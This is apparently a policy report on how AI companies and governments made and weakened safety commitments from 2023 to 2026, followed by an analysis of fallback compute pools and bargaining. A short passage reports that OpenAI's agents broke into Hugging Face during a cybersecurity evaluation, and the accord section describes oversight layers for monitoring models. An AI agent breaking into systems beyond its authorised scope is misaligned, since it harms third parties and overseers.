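Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

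A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Except for the promise on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the eleven zeros also belong to companies that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to guard. Other scores overstate what companies did. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so complied automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though its encrypted messaging hides abuse from detection.

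The study also cannot show what the promises changed. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 scores the same as one that started because of the White House. To separate the two, the researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed. They recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they have done for each commitment. The scores do show that, for nearly half of the items, an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept its promise, so companies risked little of their reputation by making those promises.

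### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Companies also wrote their own safety policies, which are more precise than the White House text. Because companies publish each version, outsiders can see how the wording has changed.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company acknowledged that under the policy it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, which is a more expensive commitment than most companies have made.

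The first test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model needed the third level of protection. It applied that level, including new barriers against help with biological weapons, as the policy required. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, it had narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic did not breach the policy, because it changed the text before it had to comply. The change did weaken its commitment on insider threats, an area in which Wang and colleagues had given credit only to Anthropic.

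Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to stop in version 3.0. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards have moved to the second list. The company would consider delaying development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

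Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while competitors carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. This situation is close to the dilemma zone in Han and colleagues' model, and the reasoning fits what the company has argued since. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most vocal advocate of slowing frontier development, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic may well be sincere about wanting a joint slowdown, but competitors were also training powerful models in 2023, when it made the original promise.

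### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

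OpenAI replaced this text on 15 April 2025. It dropped the two lower ratings and now assesses only whether a model has reached "high" or "critical" capability. OpenAI may release a model with high capability once it judges that the model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The old rule also let safeguards lower a rating, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks, but outsiders no longer have a published score to check the release against.

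OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

In the most important addition, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. A company that uses such a clause breaks no promise and need not even revise the text, because the promise already includes the reason for retreat. But the clause is more honest than an absolute promise that the company would drop under pressure, and outsiders have something to check because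 OpenAI must announce any adjustment.

Having a policy did not guarantee careful testing either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to the report, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, the lapse resulted from neglect and came to light through leaked emails and an accident.

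### A government revokes its own order

Governments have dropped AI commitments as well. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI. Most of it addressed federal agencies, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress or a notice period.

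The order was legally binding, but it lasted less than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the voluntary commitments of 2023 when the order was revoked, so they formally outlived it. They survived partly because they required so little. No official administered them, so the president could leave them in place, whereas he had to revoke the order to remove the legal duties it imposed.

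Seventeen months later, Trump brought back a weaker version of the review in the voluntary framework of June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a May draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry, including David Sacks, and the final order allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

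In early August the White House met the leading developers again and agreed on a further voluntary framework, but did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies complained. When a rule is unpublished, only the company and the officials who deal with it can know that the company has broken it, and either may prefer not to disclose it.

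### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord covers models already on sale.

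*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use, and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

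A signatory apparently wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), although both had been among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments.

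Some accounts of the same meeting, including those by Duball and Londono (2026), call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as a path towards self-regulation. The two names almost certainly refer to one document, although none of these accounts explicitly connects them. Duball lists the same six companies and four points, and quotes the phrase "robust internal controls", which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote from the accord. When the companies agreed on deadlines in December, LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, linked them to the Joint Commitment, while the White House referred to compliance with "the Accord".

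The companies agreed on these deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet and review compliance by the same day.

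LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes the pledges as voluntary, which is more accurate because no penalty has been announced. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December and then receive no findings for a year.

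The accord still improves on the 2023 text. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor far more easily than whether it has "empowered" its safety staff, which Wang and colleagues found almost impossible to judge. The auditor can also examine unpublished material, which the researchers could not. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn that an auditor exists without learning what it found.

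In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) tests accountability by whether somebody can observe an organisation's conduct, make it justify that conduct and impose consequences. The US regulator of medical devices passes, because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall. Rost judges voluntary commitments by AI companies to have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, though the ratings are his alone and he presents the patterns he finds only as hypotheses. The accord provides for observation by the auditor and some justification through the board committee, but it names nobody outside the company who can impose consequences.

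Trump called it "morally binding". He said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The task force is the body most likely to notice a missed deadline. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, they end in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline.

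Companies have reasons to comply for now. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law, and a new Congress with a Democratic majority takes office in January, just before the second set of deadlines. The June order also showed the signatories what this administration can do to a company that refuses a request, though the accord contains no such threat.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

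Two international texts followed within ten weeks. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of models "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when the testing promise applies. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because a signatory that stays silent about an incident can look bad once the incident becomes public. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

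The Dumfries House Principles came in early December, two months after King Charles III invited AI developers to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted the ten principles, and signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Almost any developer could claim to follow them already, and an outsider would struggle to disprove the claim.

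| Commitment | Who can withdraw | Cost of withdrawing | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Each company | Reputation | Researchers, where the company publishes evidence |
| A company's own safety policy | The company | Reputation, including among its staff | Anyone who compares the versions |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company; a president could also let it lapse | No announced penalty; possible hostility from the administration and a stronger case for legislation | The task force, the auditor and the board; the public for missed hiring dates |
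| Paris Call, November 2026 | Each company or government | Reputation with the other signatories | Other signatories, mainly after an incident |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Each company | Embarrassment | Hardly anyone, unless a company withdraws publicly |

### Which commitments held

Companies have mostly kept promises that helped them sell their products or cost them little. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Companies that make image and sound models scored 84 per cent on labelling their output, and many of them follow a common industry standard for doing so. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI's capabilities and limits, work that brings in little revenue.

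Commercial interest does not explain every score. Companies have strong business reasons to protect their model weights, since a thief could copy a product that was expensive to develop, yet this item had the lowest average score. It is more plausible that many companies protected their weights and published little about how than that they were careless with their most valuable property.

The promises that companies weakened were those that could have delayed their own models. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did. Both cited competitors. The reputation model predicts this when the gain from dropping a pledge grows faster than the loss of trust. Anthropic's third-level safeguards of May 2025 are the best counterevidence, because the company applied costly protections that no law required. However, it had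 first relaxed the part of the standard that was hardest to meet.

Outside checking has a shorter record. Only two companies could show that they shared information with the US government, and both had signed agreements letting a federal institute test their models. They also had the two highest overall scores. The agreements may have made them more open, or may have attracted companies that were already open. The accord's auditors could help distinguish between these explanations, because they will also examine Nvidia, which scored 50 per cent, and xAI, which the study did not cover.

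Law has helped less than one might expect, mainly because governments revise it too, as they did with the 2023 executive order and the EU's high-risk duties. But a law can penalise companies for breaking their commitments even if it lets them revise those commitments. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it or face civil penalties. They may weaken the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. Private lawsuits add a risk that companies cannot remove by revising their commitments. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs rely on computer-crime law and cite the California act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

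The accord's first deadlines will show little about which of these forces matters most, since companies this large can easily afford an auditor. A harder test would come if an auditor found serious faults in a model shortly before its release. The company would then have to either delay the release or withdraw its promise, which it can still do.

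## What makes a fallback credible

García-Herrero and Dutta want a small stock of shared computing power to make "governance commitments credible and dependence reversible". These aims are separate and opposed, because a commitment is more credible when it is harder to reverse. A hospital that runs on an American AI model is safer if it can easily switch suppliers, but it also wants its supplier to find it hard to break a promise.

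Like Schelling, Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, argues that negotiators are stronger when backing down would hurt them more. A minority government that would lose office by conceding territory can hold out better than an unelected one that can change its mind without consequence. A fallback has the opposite effect, making it easier for its owner to change course. It directly makes dependence reversible but affects promises only indirectly.

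The main indirect effect of a fallback is on enforcement, because a regulator that has an alternative can risk fining a supplier that might leave. A supplier also has more to lose by breaking a pledge when its customers can switch. The owners of a fallback can also reserve it for members that keep agreed rules. Access then works like one of Williamson's deposits, because a member that breaks the rules loses it.

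These effects do not extend to many AI promises. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause training because rivals might overtake it, and a European data centre would not have removed that worry. García-Herrero and Dutta also expect a fallback to shift the harm of a withdrawal from the user to whoever withdraws. A fallback can spare the user a disaster, but it does little to increase the harm to a government that withdraws on security grounds. It might even make withdrawal more likely, since officials in Washington would have less reason to hesitate if they knew that allied hospitals would keep running.

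### Five conditions

A fallback makes dependence reversible only if it is good enough, large enough, quick to start and beyond the control of whoever cut off the main supply. Somebody must also have the authority to use it, and should have practised doing so.

A fallback is good enough if it can do the work that cannot wait. García-Herrero and Dutta's comparison with a spare wheel fits, because a driver will accept a smaller wheel for a short distance but not for everyday driving. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act under which the most sensitive applications would have to run entirely on European technology. Respublica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* points out that if European models remain weaker at cybersecurity, the most sensitive systems will have the weakest defences. A state can avoid much of this weakness by using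 the best available model in normal times and keeping the European one ready.

A shared compute pool needs room for all its members' urgent work at once, because a cut-off hits every user on the same day. An insurer, by contrast, can cover many houses with a small reserve because they rarely burn down together. If the pool can handle only a fifth of normal demand, its owners must decide beforehand whose work goes first. Setting priorities can make even a small pool useful. If a fifth of the work accounts for three fifths of the value, serving that work preserves three times as much value as taking requests at random.

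Switching takes time even when the substitute is already running. Software written for one model may not work properly with another, staff have to test it again, and a public body may need a new security approval. Some companies have shortened the process while trying to save money. They use programs that send each task to the model that suits it best, and such a system can be built to keep working if it loses one model. According to Respublica, Siemens, Renault and Orange discussed mixing American, Chinese and European models at a conference in Paris during the Fable 5 affair. Respublica adds that somebody has to pay for testing how a system behaves when its models change.

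Whether a fallback is independent depends on the threat. A second American supplier protects a European user if the first goes bankrupt or has a technical fault, but hardly protects against an American export order. In the same month as the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan reported. A service run from China would be safer from US government intervention, but the Chinese government could interfere with it. A supplier's pledge to keep its service running cannot provide independence, since the supplier is one of the parties that might withdraw the service.

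Someone must also have the authority to switch the fallback on. If that takes a unanimous vote of ministers, the days they spend reaching agreement add to the time needed to switch. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, warn of paralysis unless European countries agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. A rehearsal tests this authority as well as the technical systems. It also shows the supplier that the fallback works. A fallback can protect its users even if nobody outside believes in it, but it will not then change how a supplier behaves. A supplier cannot inspect a government's contingency plans, but it would notice if the tax office and the courts ran for a weekend without its model.

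### The cost of an outage

Suppose that an AI service is worth one unit of value a day and goes offline for *T* days. Its users need *s* days to switch to a fallback, which then delivers a share *q* of the normal value. They lose everything for *s* days and a share 1 − *q* for the remaining *T* − *s* days, so the total loss is

*L* = *s* + (*T* − *s*)(1 − *q*).

If an outage lasts 18 days, switching takes 3 days (*s* = 3) and the fallback provides 70% of the normal value (*q* = 0.7), the loss is 3 days of value during the switch and 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 days afterwards. The total is 7.5 days of value, compared with 18 without a fallback. If switching takes as long as the outage, the fallback does not reduce the loss.

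The saving is *q*(*T* − *s*), so quality matters more the longer the outage lasts. In an 18-day outage, a better fallback with *q* = 0.9 that takes 10 days to start would leave a loss of 10.8 days, against 7.5 for the quicker, weaker one. In a 90-day outage it would leave a loss of 18 days, against 29.1. The losses are equal at 34.5 days, and on 12 June nobody knew whether the cut-off would last longer than that.

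The formula also gives a rough value for a fallback. In the 18-day example, the fallback saves 10.5 days of value. If such an outage has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the expected saving is about one day of value a year, or 0.3 per cent of what the service is worth. For a year-long outage with the same probability, the expected saving is about 7 per cent. Protection alone therefore justifies a costly reserve mainly against long outages. To justify one against short outages, a government would need to expect other benefits, such as more credible rules or better terms from the supplier.

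A fallback can make a regulator more willing to enforce rules. Suppose a regulator values the deterrent effect of fining a supplier at 10 days of service, and the supplier might respond by withdrawing for 18 days. Without a fallback, the fine is worth imposing only if the chance of withdrawal is below 56 per cent (10 divided by 18). With the fallback, the loss from withdrawal falls to 7.5 days, so the fine is worth imposing even if the supplier is certain to leave. A supplier that understands this has more reason to comply. But if the supplier could stay away for three months, the loss would be 29.1 days even with the fallback, and the regulator might hesitate again.

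Counting all days alike in these sums is a simplification. A research team can catch up on some of its lost work later, while a hospital's losses may grow with its backlog.

### The fallback that users had in June 2026

Every other Anthropic model stayed online in June, so users of Fable 5 had a fallback in the same account. They were already used to it, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. They had also had only three days to build anything on the new model. One day was probably enough for many of them to switch back.

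Test scores give a rough idea of quality. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 solved 80.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 69.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6 per cent, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. The gap is wider on FrontierCode, a harder test, where The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives 29.3, 13.4 and 5.7 per cent. If value were proportional to the share of tasks solved, and moving to another company took three days, the losses over 18 days would be as follows.

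| Fallback | Days to switch (assumed) | *q* and loss, SWE-Bench Pro | *q* and loss, FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.86; 3.3 days | 0.46; 10.2 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0.73; 7.1 days | 0.19; 15.1 days |
| None | – | 18 days | 18 days |

Value is not really proportional to test scores. For a job that only Fable 5 can do, *q* is zero. According to The Decoder, the payment company Stripe used the model to finish in one day a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months. A customer halfway through such a project would have had no real substitute, and neither would security teams that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws that other models miss. For routine programming, however, the loss was modest.

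Opus 4.8 probably had enough capacity too, because the chips that had been running Fable 5 were free for other models. But it was not an independent fallback, because the same company supplied it under the same government. Anthropic itself found that Opus 4.8 could identify the software flaws described in the report that had alarmed officials, so Commerce could have restricted the fallback too if it had applied its reasoning consistently. The narrow scope of Lutnick's letter protected European users, but they had no way to influence it.

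### Bargaining during a cut-off

A fallback can also improve the terms on which a user returns to a supplier. Suppose that resuming the service would be worth 100 to the two together, and that neither gets anything during the dispute. If they are equally patient, they will probably split the 100 evenly. If the user instead has a fallback worth 40 during the dispute, an agreement adds only 60. Splitting that 60 evenly leaves the user with 40 + 30 = 70 and the supplier with 30.

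Economists call this division the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares it with models in which the two sides take turns making offers. The comparison leads to an objection to the figure of 70, which is that the calculation should use the income each side receives while the dispute continues, not the value of an option that the user can take only by ending the talks. If such an option is worth 40, the supplier can ignore any threat to use it, because the user would be giving up 50. The threat works only if the option is worth more than 50, and even then the supplier need only match it.

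The usual names for the two are *inside options*, which pay while the talks go on, and *outside options*, which end them.

| Value of the fallback | User's share if it is an inside option | User's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Muthoo gives the example of an employee on £65,001 who asks for a rise because another firm has offered £65,000. The employer can safely refuse. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, shows how much money can depend on the distinction. A mining company has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil. Restoration would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer. Under the Nash solution, the farmer could charge $19,000 to release the company from its promise. But once the company has restored the soil,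 the farmer no longer has a release to sell. Insisting on restoration is therefore an outside option, and the company need offer only $8,000.

People seem to bargain in roughly this way. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the theory predicted deals well in comparison with the usual method, which adds outside options to the Nash formula. Wickelgren notes that the subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory.

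Pooled compute is an inside option if its users can run their work on it during the talks and return to the supplier afterwards. García-Herrero and Dutta's pool is meant to work this way, since its members would keep buying American models and negotiate their re-entry after a cut-off. The pool would become an outside option if moving took so much work that nobody would move back, for example because a ministry had to rewrite its software and cancel its contract. With a fallback worth 40, users would get 70 if they could easily return and 50 if they could not.

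The objection is weaker when talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls. Each side's prospects after a collapse then also affect the bargain, as Muthoo explains with the example of a house sale that might fall through if the market rises. A European customer is in this position if its American supplier could at any time receive an order not to resume service. Even a fallback that the customer would adopt only permanently would improve its terms.

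These numbers also depend on other assumptions about the bargaining. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version in which delay costs each side a fixed sum per day, and the side with the lower cost can take nearly everything. In that version, a fallback that cut the user's daily loss from 10 to 6 would achieve almost nothing against a supplier losing 5 a day, but would win almost the whole gain against one losing 7. The paper also reports that threats to walk out can become believable if a bargainer can leave as soon as the other refuses an offer, without waiting for a counter-offer.

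The party that withdrew the service may also benefit from the cut-off. If the user gets *u* from its fallback and the other side gets *v* from the cut-off, the user's share is 50 + (*u* − *v*)/2. With *u* and *v* both at 40, the user is back at 50. A government that believes a cut-off protects national security may value it highly, and if *u* and *v* add up to 100 or more, there is nothing left to negotiate. The user also needs to be included in the negotiations. In June Anthropic and the US government settled the terms between themselves, and a European pool would not have strengthened European users' position in those talks or their right to take part.

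### A standing reserve or the ability to build one

A reserve of computing power costs money even when no one needs it. Muthoo mentions a famous case in which a government paid for a reserve of coal despite the expense. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board build up about a year's stock so that the government could outlast the union.

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a different kind of preparation, *AI latency*, the capacity to produce a "good enough" model quickly after losing access to the best ones. The term comes from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but its large civilian nuclear industry, stock of separated plutonium and expertise would let it build them fairly fast if it chose to.

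Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that a group of willing countries run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. Singapore already does this with SEA-LION, a state-backed project built on models such as Llama and Qwen. The countries would invest in shared data sets and computing infrastructure, and keep people at home who understand every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy some open-source AI and routinely practise switching between providers. They would also agree on triggers for a crisis build-up and on an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ward-Jackson and McBride contrast this plan with building a full set of European digital technology, which they cite an estimate as saying would cost $300 billion and take ten years.

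The proposal includes two fallbacks with very different switching times. Engineers who have already adapted a downloaded model could put it into service within days if they had chips to run it on. Training a general-purpose model after the crisis began would probably take months. That would not have helped in June, because the order lasted only 18 days.

In a long outage, the two approaches work best together. Suppose access disappears for a year. A reserve that starts in 3 days but runs an older model, with *q* = 0.5, leaves a loss of 184 days of value. A new model that takes 90 days to build and delivers *q* = 0.8 leaves a loss of 145 days. If the reserve handles the urgent work until the new model is ready, the loss falls to about 102 days. These figures are invented, but combining the two helps whenever the reserve starts sooner and the later substitute is better.

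Latency has an advantage in keeping up to date. Chips bought in 2026 fall further behind each year, while a team that adapts new models every few months stays current and can do useful work for businesses and ministries in the meantime. Latency still requires hardware, and Ward-Jackson and McBride's own plan includes shared computing infrastructure.

The nuclear comparison also overstates how much a fallback deters. A nuclear weapon threatens an attacker with harm, whereas a replacement model only reduces the harm from a cut-off. That may discourage a government from cutting off AI to extract concessions, but it would make no difference to one that only wants to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands, which was the stated purpose in June.

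### Uranium, oil and trade with Iran

Governments have built fallbacks for other things they feared losing, and three of these show how the conditions work in practice. In Kazakhstan, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for member states whose normal supply has failed. The IAEA says the uranium suits the most common type of reactor and could power a large city for three years. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* reports that it fills 60 cylinders and that one reload of a typical reactor takes 32. The bank could therefore help one or two reactors through a crisis, but not a country with dozens.

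The uranium bank is also slow. The first delivery to its site took four weeks, and a country drawing on the bank would still have to turn the uranium into fuel. A fallback that took four weeks would have been useless in the Fable 5 affair, but a reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its operator can see a shortage coming. How fast a fallback must be depends on how long its users can wait, and a hospital or tax office that uses AI all day cannot wait long.

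The bank's strength is clear authority. The IAEA's published rules let its Director General decide on a request by applying criteria that the agency's board approved in advance. The country must have been unable to buy uranium elsewhere because of exceptional circumstances, and it must pay the full cost of restocking. It must also have accepted comprehensive inspections, with no finding that it diverted nuclear material and no inspection dispute before the board. These inspection conditions also help back non-proliferation rules, because a state that breaks its commitments loses its claim on the reserve. An AI pool could likewise be closed to members that ignored agreed safety standards.

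Independence is less certain. The IAEA owns the uranium, but the shipments have to leave a landlocked country by train, and the agency needed transit agreements with Russia and China. Russia also maintains a separate guaranteed reserve with the IAEA's approval, but that reserve would do little for a country that feared being cut off by Moscow.

The IAEA's fuel bank is still untested. It opened in December 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported that no country had requested its uranium. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from withholding fuel to apply political pressure, or the commercial market may have met demand on its own. The IAEA keeps the stock ready to ship and regularly recertifies the cylinders for international transport.

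Oil stocks have been used much more. Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers had cut off oil to some of them. IEA members that are net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Such a stock can replace all net imports for 90 days or a tenth of them for 900. A data centre's capacity is not used up like oil, but its chips limit how much computing it can deliver each day, so a pool that is too small at the start of an outage remains too small however long the outage lasts.

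The IEA's members have released oil together several times. In January 1991 they approved a plan six days before the air war against Iraq began, and activated it within hours of the first strikes. In 2005 they agreed on a release four days after Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they agreed on two releases totalling about 180 million barrels. The agency also holds regular emergency exercises and has members review one another's preparations. Oil companies and exporters can therefore judge the fallback by its record.

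The IEA's history also bears on Ward-Jackson and McBride's idea of an agreed trigger. Under its founding treaty, members share oil if supplies fall by at least 7 per cent, but in all of the episodes above they negotiated smaller, more flexible releases instead. A trigger set high enough to be uncontroversial may be too high for most crises, leaving members to decide quickly without it. IEA members managed this partly because most of the oil was on their own territory and no supplier could recall it.

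INSTEX met almost none of these conditions. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which threatened to shut foreign companies out of the American market if they traded with Iran. In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company in Paris, to let trade continue without payments to or from Iran. A European firm importing from Iran would pay a European firm exporting to Iran, and a partner body in Tehran would settle the Iranian side the same way.

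The channel opened only for food, medicine and medical equipment, and it took fourteen months to complete its first transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000. The EU had exported more than €10 billion of goods to Iran in 2017. The channel never completed a second transaction, and its owners, by then ten European countries, closed the company in 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction.

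Iran's conduct was part of the problem, but the more basic problem was that INSTEX's intended users were exposed to American pressure. The three governments owned INSTEX outright, and Washington could not shut it down, but it could threaten the banks and exporters meant to use it. Most of them valued their American business far more than anything they could sell in Iran. A publicly owned AI pool would have the same weakness if its members' companies were afraid to run their work on it.

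INSTEX also shows that a promise may not be kept if its fallback fails. Under the nuclear deal, which was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for trade. Once the Americans had left, the Europeans needed a working payment channel to keep their side of the deal. By the time INSTEX handled its only shipment, in March 2020, Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium.

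## How a shared pool of compute would work and how large it must be

García-Herrero and Dutta list seven mechanisms states could use to govern AI systems they do not own. Only one, pooled compute, consists of hardware.

"Policy as code" builds legal requirements, such as limits on where data may go, into AI systems and purchasing contracts, so governments rely less on suing afterwards. Routing control lets a government decide which models may process which data, and where the work goes if the first choice fails. Evaluation capacity is the ability to test models independently. Cross-border data compacts let data move between countries while the country of origin keeps its rights over it. Reliability governance limits the hidden risk that builds up when organisations deploy AI faster than they can test it. Market leverage means providers must meet agreed standards before selling in a large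 combined market.

If a supplier cuts off access, control over routing depends on the pool. A health ministry can specify that patient records go to a trusted model if its usual supplier disappears, but the instruction is useless unless a machine somewhere can run that model. García-Herrero and Dutta want members to agree on data, audits, reliability and disputes before building anything. Otherwise, they argue, a state that puts compute into a pool run on another member's terms "has exchanged one external master for another". They leave most other details to negotiation and don't give a size for the pool or a rule for emergencies.

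### Buying and running the pool

The closest existing model is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. Under its 2021 founding regulation, the EU offered up to €3.08 billion, provided that participating states at least matched it. The Commission may reduce or suspend its payments if they don't.

EuroHPC JU is using a different method for its planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that private consortia will build and run. Governments will buy time on the chips, and the consortia will fund the rest of the investment. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) cap the EU's payments at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must pay at least as much as the EU.

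A government that owns a machine can stop other people's jobs in an emergency, but a customer can do so only if its contract allows it. Under the tender, public and commercial work share the schedule. The operator must give priority to exceptionally heavy public jobs, such as training a large model, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. A hospital system that has just lost its AI supplier would send the pool millions of small requests rather than one heavy job. If a pool rents time on someone else's machine, its contract should therefore guarantee a fixed number of chips within, say, an hour, and set the compensation for customers who lose their place.

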